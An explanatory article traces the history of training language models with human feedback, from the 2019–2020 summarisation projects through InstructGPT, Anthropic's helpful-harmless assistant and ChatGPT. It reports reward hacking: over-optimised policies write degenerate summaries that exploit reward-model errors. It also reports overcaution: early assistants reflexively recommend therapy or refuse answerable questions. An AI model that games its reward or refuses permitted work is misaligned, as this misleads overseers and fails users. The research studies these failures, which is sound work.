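Ziegler and colleagues call their models "smart copiers" because they were selective about what they copied. The Reddit model began its summary with the first three words of the post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so this selectivity may not come from human feedback.

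Copying had the advantage of accuracy. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model for statements that the source did not support. The copying model was accurate in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. A model trained to imitate the reference summaries was accurate in only 8 and 19, because it often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly.

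The labelling instructions help explain why the model came to copy so much. They told labellers to reject summaries containing information that was not in the text, but did not tell them to reject copying. The original model sometimes copied, and those summaries were usually accurate, so labellers chose them and RL made copying more common.

This doesn't fully explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers favoured copied sentences as a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in the article is much quicker than judging whether a paraphrase is fair. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time. Researchers and labellers agreed 46% of the time according to the paper's main text, or 38% according to its appendix. Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

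Such shortcuts were hard to catch because the project gathered labels "online", meaning that people judged the latest policy's summaries while training continued. The program retrained the reward model 19 times during this process. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the policy might already have learned from that person's answers.

The alternative was to collect all labels "offline", on summaries by the original model only. This worked equally well for the style tasks but apparently not for summaries. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the online model to the offline one 71% of the time according to the paper's text, but 64% according to its results table. Both figures are uncertain because training runs varied a lot. For example, in the same table, the Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

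The reference summaries were also a weak standard of comparison. One Reddit user summed up several paragraphs about a favourite musician as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The news references came from the highlights printed with each article. Stiennon and colleagues later examined 143 judgements in which labellers had scored both these highlights and the article's first three sentences. In 20 of them, the labeller had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. Of those 20 highlights, 13 left out a key point, often because their writers assumed that readers had seen the headline, and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

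The labellers had some reason to prefer the copied sentences, but the researchers wanted a model that could restate a text in its own words, and the labels did not measure that. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed this problem, just as they would not have fixed the problem with the robot hand that only seemed to hold an object.

### What changed in 2020

In their 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues set out to improve the labels. They gave up online collection and instead sent labellers a large batch of comparisons, retrained on everything collected so far, and then sent another batch. This left time to check the labellers' work before training a model on it.

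The researchers also worked much more closely with the labellers, whom they paid by the hour rather than per comparison. New labellers went through paid training that showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later they could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours or discuss disagreements on video calls. The researchers dismissed the weakest labellers.

The labelling task discouraged shortcuts. Before seeing the post, labellers read each summary and wrote down what they understood from it. This exposed vague phrases that would have seemed clear to someone who had already read the post. Labellers then compared two summaries instead of four, and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better.

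Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a set of comparisons that both groups judged, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. With two options, random answers would agree 50% of the time, so these figures are not directly comparable with the ones from 2019. The 77% also comes from summaries by a single model. For the whole training set, the researchers estimated agreement at about 73%.

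Some of the remaining disagreement reflects close calls. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) reanalysed the project's data in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They described one pair of summaries that split 22 voters evenly and another on which all 22 agreed. They also trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons with different levels of agreement. The model trained on the most disputed comparisons was the least accurate, but the best model was trained on a mixture of easy and disputed comparisons, not on those with the most agreement. A project that kept only the comparisons everyone found obvious could lose useful information about small differences in quality.

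The models were also different, with 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters and a design like that of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. The researchers trained them only on Reddit posts, because copying the opening sentences summarises a news article well but a Reddit post poorly. They kept posts whose writers had included summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so that differences in length would matter less. More than half of these posts came from a single forum about relationships.

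### Results on Reddit posts and news

The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. Labellers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. A larger model trained on human feedback did better still, with 45% of its summaries earning an overall score of 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the Reddit users' summaries.

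Part of this advantage came from length. The trained models used most of the space allowed, and longer summaries can cover more of a post. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted labellers' choices from the systems that wrote the summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. They estimated that if the summaries had been equally long, labellers would still have preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model to the references about 65% of the time, roughly five percentage points less than without the correction. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the imitation model of the same size.

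The models no longer copied heavily, as the 2019 models had. The researchers measured copying as the share of neighbouring word pairs in a summary that also appeared, in the same order, in the post. The share was 46% for the larger feedback model and 49% for the imitation model of the same size. For pretrained models without further training, it was between 61% and 76%.

The models also worked on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, although they had trained only on Reddit posts. Labellers gave the larger model's summaries an average score of 5.25 out of 7. A model of the same size trained on news highlights scored 5.4, and the highlights themselves scored 5.54, but the Reddit-trained model's summaries were little more than half as long. The first three sentences of each article scored highest, at 6.23, but were also by far the longest.

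The reward model had learned more than simple surface features. When researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, for example so that the wrong partner complained, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only about 65% of the time.

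### The missing comparison with demonstrations

Training the larger model with RL took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for most of a year. Collecting the labels took thousands of hours of paid work and a great deal of the researchers' time.

The results of Stiennon and colleagues show that the whole procedure works, but not that it beats spending the same money on better examples. The imitation models had learned from whatever summaries Reddit users wrote, whereas the feedback models benefited from thousands of hours of careful judgement by labellers. To tell whether comparisons and RL were responsible for the improvement, the researchers would have had to pay the same labellers to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries, and then train a model to imitate those. They acknowledge that they did not do this because it would have cost too much.

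A follow-up project by many of the same people filled part of the gap. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, had the same labellers write example summaries of book passages and compare summaries by models. They then trained models with 6 billion parameters on different mixtures:

| Human data | Result |
|---|---|
| 5,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons | About as good as 10,000 examples |
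| 10,000 examples and 10,000 comparisons | Clearly better than 20,000 examples |

Collecting a comparison also took only a third as long as collecting an example. So comparisons were a better use of time once the model had learned from enough examples to write reasonable summaries. This supports the 2020 project's approach, although the test used book passages and a single round of RL.

The main aim of the book project was to summarise whole novels, which few labellers have time to read before every judgement. The largest model, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, summarised short sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the book. At each level, a labeller only had to compare the output with the text or summaries it was made from.

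For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books. They gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, which some human summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events. The method could also lose context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for a character's "hand" for a dance, and the model summarised this as a marriage proposal.

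### Over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues looked for the kind of failure behind the endless Pong rallies in summarisation, and measured how it developed. They trained a series of policies against one early reward model, using weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries.

The summaries improved at first. With further training, the reward model predicted that people would like them more and more, but the labellers' approval levelled off and then fell. Eventually, a higher predicted preference went with a worse summary.

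The final policies of the 2020 project were 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, while one of the over-optimised policies was about 250 nats away. Given a post about a broken fridge, the over-optimised policy wrote: "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of other posts had nearly the same wording, with a different person called stubborn, and usually ended in a misspelt plea for help. They still gave a rough idea of each post, so the reward model's scores depended at least partly on the content.

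A separate test revealed a weakness that may explain the pleas. The researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries. The smaller of the final reward models scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time. Posts asking for advice were common in the training data, and the model had apparently learned to reward the request even where it did not belong.

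Optimising for ROUGE, an automatic measure of shared words, causes the same problem. When the researchers selected summaries for high ROUGE scores, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than it did with their reward models.

Measuring these curves precisely would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of texts and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They could then train a policy against a small model and score the results with the gold model.

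The gold score rose and then fell, as human approval had done. For RL, it followed a simple formula:

gold score = d (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants for a given reward model. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a small change in the constants can move the peak a long way. If a is 2.5 times b, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and if a is 3 times b, it comes at about 55.

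Larger reward models gave better results, mainly because b was smaller. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of any size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues also found that policies trained with and without the KL penalty had the same gold score at any given distance from the starting point. The penalty only made the policy stop at a shorter distance, which ending training early would also have done. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their particular settings.

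Random error explains part of the gap between the predicted and the true score. Suppose a reward model's score equals the true quality plus random error, and that quality and error follow bell curves of the same width. Outputs with very high scores will then tend to have both high quality and errors that raise their score, so each extra point of score will bring only half a point of quality on average. But quality would still rise with the score. Since it actually falls, the errors must be larger or more systematic for unusual texts, as they were for the pleas for help.

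The gold model makes these measurements possible but limits what they can show. It was trained on human labels, so any mistake that people consistently make, such as approving of a summary because it copies the source text, counts as correct in these experiments. The experiments measure how well a small reward model approximates a large one, but not the gap between what labellers choose and what researchers want, which also affects real training.

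Some later methods leave out the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that their results also get worse with too much training, and that the formula for RL fits these results well when GPT-4 is the judge. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

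Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the number of comparisons affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, the greatest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

√ min(log M, K)

The idea behind it is that training resembles picking the best of many random candidates. More candidates give a better winner, but each further improvement takes many times more of them. To find a better candidate, a policy must be able to move far enough from its starting point, which K limits, and the comparisons must contain enough information to identify that candidate, which log M limits.

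Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable score. For the smallest reward model, a formula using log M without the square root fitted about equally well, but both fitted far better than any formula in which the benefit grew in proportion to M or its square root. The team selected or reweighted existing texts instead of training a policy with RL, so the exact numbers may not carry over to RL training.

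If the rule holds, collecting more comparisons is a slow way to improve a model. Going from a thousand to a million would raise the maximum gain by only about 41%. The rule also suggests that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the 64,832 comparisons of 2020, that logarithm is about 11, not far from the 14 and 18 nats that Stiennon and colleagues found by experiment.

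## Third meaning: training chat models to follow instructions

Ouyang and colleagues applied the summarisation method to the range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent to GPT-3, including stories, advertisements, translations, exam questions and replies to emails. A summariser does only one task, and its labellers know what a good summary should do, but here one model had to handle all of these requests.

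### Any request a customer might type

Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. Customers who used an early InstructGPT model there saw a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from each customer, removed personal information from the training set and used some customers' prompts only for testing.

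Customers seldom typed plain instructions into the original GPT-3, so OpenAI had few to collect at first. Labellers wrote the first prompts themselves, basing some on the uses that people had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained a first model on example answers, released it to customers in early 2021 and collected the prompts they sent it.

Nearly half of the prompts (45.6%) asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12.4% were general questions, 11.2% asked for ideas and 8.4% were chat. Summarisation, the only task in the previous project, made up 4.2%. About 96% of the data was in English.

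Labellers, not the customers, judged the answers. They guessed from the prompt alone what its writer wanted, and judged each answer against that guess. Some prompts gave very little indication of this (one of the paper's examples is just "start with where"), and labellers could skip a prompt if its purpose was very unclear.

They also had to decide what mattered most when an answer was helpful but untrue or harmful. While producing training data, labellers put helpfulness to the user first. For the final tests, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. The reward model therefore learned different priorities from those the labellers used to grade the finished models.

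### Example answers and rankings

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Candidates took a screening test. They marked sensitive passages, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests, and the researchers chose people whose judgements mostly matched their own. The contractors then supplied two kinds of data, for the first two of the three training stages:

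| Stage | Prompts by labellers | Prompts from customers | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of several answers |
| RL | 0 | 31,144 | None |

For SFT, the researchers trained GPT-3 on the roughly 13,000 examples for 16 passes. The model was already overfitting after the first pass, but they continued because labellers preferred its answers after more passes.

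For the reward model, a labeller ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. Most answers came from SFT models and some from models already trained with RL. Ranking collects many comparisons at once, because four answers form 6 pairs and nine form 36. The 33,000 rankings therefore contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less any ties, compared with about 65,000 in the 2020 summarisation project.

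These pairs are not independent, however. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model met the same answers again and again, and it overfitted within a single pass through the data. They solved this by keeping each ranking together. The reward model scores every answer once, the program computes the usual Bradley–Terry loss for all the pairs, and the network changes only after seeing the average:

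loss for one prompt = − (1 / number of pairs) × Σ log P(labeller's choice)

Dividing by the number of pairs also stops a ranking of nine answers from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

InstructGPT came in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all trained with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could sometimes predict choices better, but its training was less stable. Using it would also have taken much more compute, because PPO would have needed a value function of the same size.

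Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, roughly as often as the researchers in the 2020 project had agreed about summaries. That rate is high given how much more varied the requests were.

### The alignment tax and the pretraining term

The last stage was PPO with a KL penalty, as in the summarisation work. The policy answered customers' prompts 256,000 times in all.

Labellers liked the first models trained this way, but the training had made the models worse at some standard academic tests. Ouyang and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for the ability a model loses when it is trained to behave as people want. They worried that a large loss would give developers a reason to use more capable models that hadn't been trained this way.

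Their remedy was to keep practising the original task. During RL, the model also trained on ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data, with eight such passages for every answer it wrote. The full quantity that training tries to increase is

average of [ r − β log(π / π_SFT) ] + γ × average of [ log π(pretraining text) ]

The first average is the penalised reward from the summarisation projects, with the SFT model as the starting point and β = 0.02. The second average is higher when the policy gives more probability to real passages of text, and γ = 27.8 sets its weight. "InstructGPT" normally refers to the models trained with both terms.

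The largest models' scores show the tax and how much of it the second term recovered. Each question in these tests came after some worked examples, and higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RL only | RL with pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (passages that require arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
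| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Without worked examples, the recovery was less complete. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and InstructGPT 15.2. The SFT model already had most of that loss, so RL was probably not the main cause.

The researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty on the smallest model to hold the policy close to where it started, measuring the distance from the original GPT-3. Even with β at 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, the scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the answers the policy writes to customers' prompts. It does not directly limit changes in how the model handles other kinds of text, which the pretraining passages do cover.

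The whole procedure took far less computation than pretraining. By the researchers' figures, the final training run of the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% as much as pretraining GPT-3.

### Results against GPT-3

Labellers preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. GPT-3 does better when its prompt begins with examples of good answers, so two of the researchers each spent an hour competing to find the best opening for its prompts. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the winning opening.

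Labellers even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The small model was better at giving customers what they seemed to want, but it did not necessarily know more. On the SQuAD test with worked examples, for instance, it scored 58 to the large GPT-3's 70.

The test prompts favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for its earlier versions. When the researchers repeated the comparison with prompts customers had written for GPT-3, the results changed little.

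InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% vs. 41% of the time) on tasks that require the model to use only the information it has been given, such as summarising a document. InstructGPT was also more likely to follow explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs.

When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two models differed little. When asked for offensive text, InstructGPT produced more toxic output than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions.

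InstructGPT showed about as much social bias as GPT-3. One test measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to "he" or "she" in sentences such as one about a mechanic finishing a repair. On a scale where 1 means no preference, the large GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. When asked to be respectful and unbiased, InstructGPT favored one pronoun more strongly, which counts as more bias on this measure.

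The method also worked on requests that were rare in training. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and write a story in French about a time-travelling frog, although it often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

Other failures can be traced to the training data. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain to leave its altered state. Few training prompts contained a false assumption, so the model got little training in rejecting one. It could also be too cautious, replying that nobody can accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. The researchers suspect this happened because they told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

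### What SFT contributed and what RL added

Since InstructGPT learned from both example answers and rankings, its 85% win rate over GPT-3 does not show how much RL contributed. The researchers therefore also tested the SFT model, which learned only from the example answers. Labellers preferred GPT-3 with a good prompt to GPT-3 alone, the SFT model to both, and the RL models to all three. The largest InstructGPT beat the SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time in direct comparisons.

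SFT depended heavily on suitable examples. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks rephrased as instructions. They used about a million examples from each, yet the FLAN model beat the SFT model only 30% of the time, and the T0 model only 27%. Academic tasks tend to have answers that a program can check, such as a category or a short fact, while most customers wanted ideas or original writing.

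RL seems to have mattered more for truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, an automatic grader rated 25% of the large GPT-3's answers both true and informative, compared with 27% of the SFT model's and 69% of InstructGPT's. The researchers acknowledge that the grader overstated the gains from RL. Human judges found a small but statistically significant improvement over GPT-3.

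The 73% win rate over SFT also reflects differences other than RL. Nearly nine in ten of the SFT prompts came from labellers, while customers supplied most of the reward model's prompts and all of the RL stage's. The test prompts came from customers too, so the RL models had been trained on far more requests of that kind. They also started from a slightly different SFT model, trained for only two passes through the examples and with some pretraining text mixed in.

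The SFT baseline had already benefited a little from the rankings, though, because the researchers used the reward model to choose its best version. The 73% measures the combined value of the rankings, the extra customer prompts and RL. As in the 2020 project, nobody paid the labellers to spend the same time writing more example answers, so it is unknown how well SFT alone could have done.

### Whose preferences the model learned

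The preferences used to train the model came first from the contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues say explicitly that they did not train it on "human values" in general. Of the nineteen contractors who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Most comparisons were judged by only one person, so the data usually gave no sign that others might have disagreed.

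The researchers' preferences also affected the data, since they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers influenced the result through the prompts they sent. For most of the project, people joined the service from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees, so the group overrepresented the company's own contacts. A customer's interests may also differ from those of the public who use its product. For example, a business might want a chatbot that keeps people talking for as long as possible.

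To see whether the model had learned only the tastes of 40 people, the researchers hired new labellers who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. In another experiment, reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers whose data they were trained on and 70% of those made by other labellers in the team.

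Both results suggest that the models had learned something these workers shared. But the new labellers came from the same two companies, so the test could not show whether people with different backgrounds would agree. Ouyang and colleagues doubt that any one model could satisfy everyone. They suggest that different groups might have models trained or prompted to reflect their own values, though these models could still affect people outside the group.

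### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when this could cause harm, which its developers call perhaps its greatest limitation. Another AI company, Anthropic, took up the problem in April 2022 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) also made conversation the format for every task, arguing that almost any written task can take that form and that people find conversations natural to judge.

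Workers hired online chatted with a 52-billion-parameter language model. At each turn the model gave two replies, and the worker chose one and continued from there. In one version of the task, workers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and chose the more harmful reply. The workers made about 118,000 comparisons in the first version and 44,000 in the second.

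The workers received much less direction than OpenAI's labellers. Bai and colleagues mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety would make up for lighter checking. About 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the early data, and the researchers kept those who wrote the most sophisticated and varied conversations. They did not select workers for agreeing with their own choices, and the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time.

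The researchers also did no SFT on example answers. They started with a model trained to behave as if its prompt began with sample conversations featuring a good assistant. They compare this technique, called context distillation, to simple prompting. In their view, the only essential steps are collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and RL.

### Why the assistant kept recommending therapy

The two aims often conflict. A refusal is usually the less helpful reply to an ordinary question but the less harmful reply to a dangerous one. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison tended to choose the wrong reply on the other kind, scoring much worse than chance. Reward models trained on both kinds could handle both, and larger models did better.

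Some early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything slightly sensitive, advising users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or other professional help. When the researchers scored harmlessness and helpfulness separately, the harmlessness score was near the top of the range in the training data, while helpfulness still had room to improve. RL had raised the harmlessness score first because it was easier to raise, since a model can do well on dangerous requests just by recognising and refusing them.

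The red-teaming method made this worse. Workers always chose the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from there, so the data contained many examples of what the model should avoid but few of a really good answer to someone with bad intentions. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that could behave like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using more of the ordinary requests in RL, and recommended that future projects have workers choose the better reply instead.

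Honesty was another weakness. The researchers told workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. In one test, on a question about how American presidential elections work, the reward model scored a detailed answer with several errors much higher than a simple admission of not knowing. The researchers had written both answers, while the reward model had trained only on text by models, which may partly explain the mistake.

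### New comparisons every week

In the last phase of the project, the researchers deployed their latest RL models to the workers, collected new comparisons, and trained new reward models and policies about once a week for five weeks. As in the robot project, they did this to keep the reward model reliable as the policy improved.

The workers clearly preferred the resulting models, but these also had more data and better settings, so the researchers ran a fairer test with two sets of about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One set came entirely from the starting model, and the other came in equal parts from the starting model, a system that generated several replies and picked the highest-scoring one, and the weekly RL models. With all other settings the same, workers preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the source of the comparisons mattered as well as their number.

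To study over-optimisation, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each. They trained a policy with one and used the other only to check it. The two sets of scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave the policy higher scores than the second did, a sign that the policy had begun to benefit from errors specific to the first. The test can't detect errors that both reward models share, such as giving high scores to replies with broken links.

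For much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Bai and colleagues offer an explanation. Let δ be the size of a small change to the policy. The KL divergence is zero when δ is zero and can never be negative, so it has no term proportional to δ and begins with one proportional to δ². The reward, though, can change in direct proportion to δ, because nobody has yet trained the starting policy to maximise it. So:

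KL ≈ c₁ δ² and reward gain ≈ c₂ δ, which gives reward gain ≈ (c₂ / √c₁) × √KL

Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues used the same square root in the formula they published later that year.

The Anthropic team used a very weak KL penalty, with β at 0.001, and thought it might be unnecessary. At OpenAI, labellers rated InstructGPT poorly when it was trained without the penalty. The two projects differed in so many other ways that it is hard to say why their findings differed.

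They also reached different results on the alignment tax. Anthropic trained without a pretraining term. Its small models did worse on standard tests after RL, but its models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when tested without worked examples and did about as well as before with them. The choice of tests may explain much of the disagreement, as Anthropic did not use the reading and translation tests on which InstructGPT had lost most. But both companies used HellaSwag, and on that test Anthropic's larger models improved while OpenAI's largest model got worse without the pretraining term.

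Later that year, Anthropic replaced part of the human feedback with AI feedback. The assistant in *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* (2022) still learned helpfulness from people's comparisons but learned harmlessness from an AI system's judgements.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and called it a "sibling model" to InstructGPT. It trained ChatGPT with RLHF, using the same methods as for InstructGPT but collecting the data slightly differently (OpenAI, 2022).

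The changes adapted those methods to conversation. For SFT, people OpenAI calls AI trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue form. For the reward model, trainers chatted with the bot. OpenAI then picked one of the bot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. OpenAI then trained the model with PPO and repeated the process several times. It started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which is newer than the GPT-3 behind InstructGPT.

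The announcement has no figures for the number of trainers or rankings, and no test of how much each stage contributed. The known figures and test results come from InstructGPT and may not hold exactly for ChatGPT.

OpenAI said that ChatGPT was often wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. The summarisation researchers had met a similar bias, but they could limit the length of a summary and correct for the bias in their results. This is harder with a chatbot, because its answers have no single right length.

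ChatGPT also sometimes gave answers that sounded plausible but were wrong. OpenAI said this was hard to fix, partly because RL training had no source of truth, and a trainer can prefer a false statement without noticing the error. OpenAI also found that training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could have answered correctly.

The third reason is that SFT examples reflect what the trainer knows, while the best answer depends on what the model knows. Suppose a trainer correctly names the architect of an obscure building. The example is harmless if the model learned that fact in pretraining. If it didn't, imitating the example teaches it to name someone confidently even when it doesn't know the answer.

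### Human preferences among the training stages of 2025 and 2026

In a May 2025 post about updates to ChatGPT, OpenAI described a broader process with the same outline. The company fine-tunes a pretrained model on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", then runs RL with reward signals "from a variety of sources". In 2022, people had written the example answers, sometimes with a model's help, and the reward had come only from a model of their rankings.

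Another kind of RL had also become central. OpenAI's reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes RL as the way they learn to do this. In training, they learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. For many reasoning tasks, a program can check the final answer, so the reward does not have to come from human preferences.

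People still contribute training data for these models. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI lists material that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate" as one source, and the GPT-5.6 card has the same wording. This material could include rankings, example answers or many other things.

Anthropic is more direct about comparisons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, describes workers who help to improve the company's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection and adversarial testing closely resemble the two tasks that Anthropic's workers did in 2022. But the stated aim of the training after pretraining is now to make the assistant's behaviour match the values in a written constitution, whereas in 2022 the company largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and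 "harmful" meant.

Neither company's summary of its training gives the number of human comparisons or how much they count beside the other sources of reward.

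## What changed between the three

In this table, the robot column describes only the backflip, not the other robot tasks or the Atari games.

| | Robot (2017) | Summaries (2019 and 2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random movement | Pretrained model (2019), SFT model (2020) | GPT-3 after SFT |
| What people compared | Two clips of 1.5 seconds | Four summaries (2019), two summaries (2020) | Four to nine answers to one prompt |
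| Who judged | The researchers | Paid labellers | About 40 paid labellers |
| Number of judgements | 900 | 60,000 per model (2019), 64,832 (2020) | 33,207 rankings |
| When the reward arrives | At every time step | Once, after the whole summary | Once, after the whole answer |
| What kept the policy in bounds | New comparisons throughout training | KL penalty, plus new comparisons in 2019 | KL penalty and practice on pretraining text |
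| What counted as success | It looks like a good backflip | Labellers prefer it to a human-written summary | Labellers prefer it to GPT-3's answer |

### Learning from nothing or selecting existing abilities

Hopper's policy began as a network with random weights and had to learn by practice how to push off, rotate and land, guided by the comparisons. The reward model also started untrained, and for the robot tasks it was a small network with two layers of 64 units. In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on comparisons of random play before using it to train the policy, because the policy might have learned habits from an untrained reward model that it could not unlearn.

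A pretrained language model can already write a summary, at least occasionally, and RL changes how often it writes each kind. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the original model's probability for each text by a factor that depends on the reward, so no reward can raise a probability of zero. In theory this rules out very little, since a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability and the factor can be enormous. RL is limited more tightly by the fact that it learns only from texts the policy writes. The 2020 policies wrote a million summaries each during training, so a kind of summary that appears once in a billion attempts would probably never come up unless earlier training had made it more likely.

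Stiennon and colleagues also tried selection in its plainest form, without RL. They had the SFT model write N summaries of a post, scored them with the reward model and kept the best. The KL divergence of this procedure from the SFT model has a simple formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Choosing the best of 64 summaries moves the output 3.2 nats from the starting model, and choosing the best of 512 moves it 5.2. Reaching the 14 nats of the larger final policy would require generating about 3.3 million summaries of every post and keeping only one. RL can therefore move a model much further than sampling can, although some of that distance may come from changes that don't improve quality.

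OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes InstructGPT's training as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Its argument is that this training was too small compared with pretraining to teach the model much. That is plausible but indirect, since a small amount of training can still teach a narrow skill. An example in the InstructGPT paper is more direct evidence. InstructGPT could explain part of a short computer program, although its feedback data contained very little code, and the original GPT-3 already answered the same question about half the time. But the researchers hand-picked the example, and InstructGPT's answer was not quite correct.

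The starting point also explains why only the language projects had a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the original. GPT-3 could already write coherent sentences, so labellers didn't have to teach it that, and the penalty preserved its grammar and knowledge. Hopper started out moving randomly, so the same penalty would have preserved the random movement.

### One reply, one score

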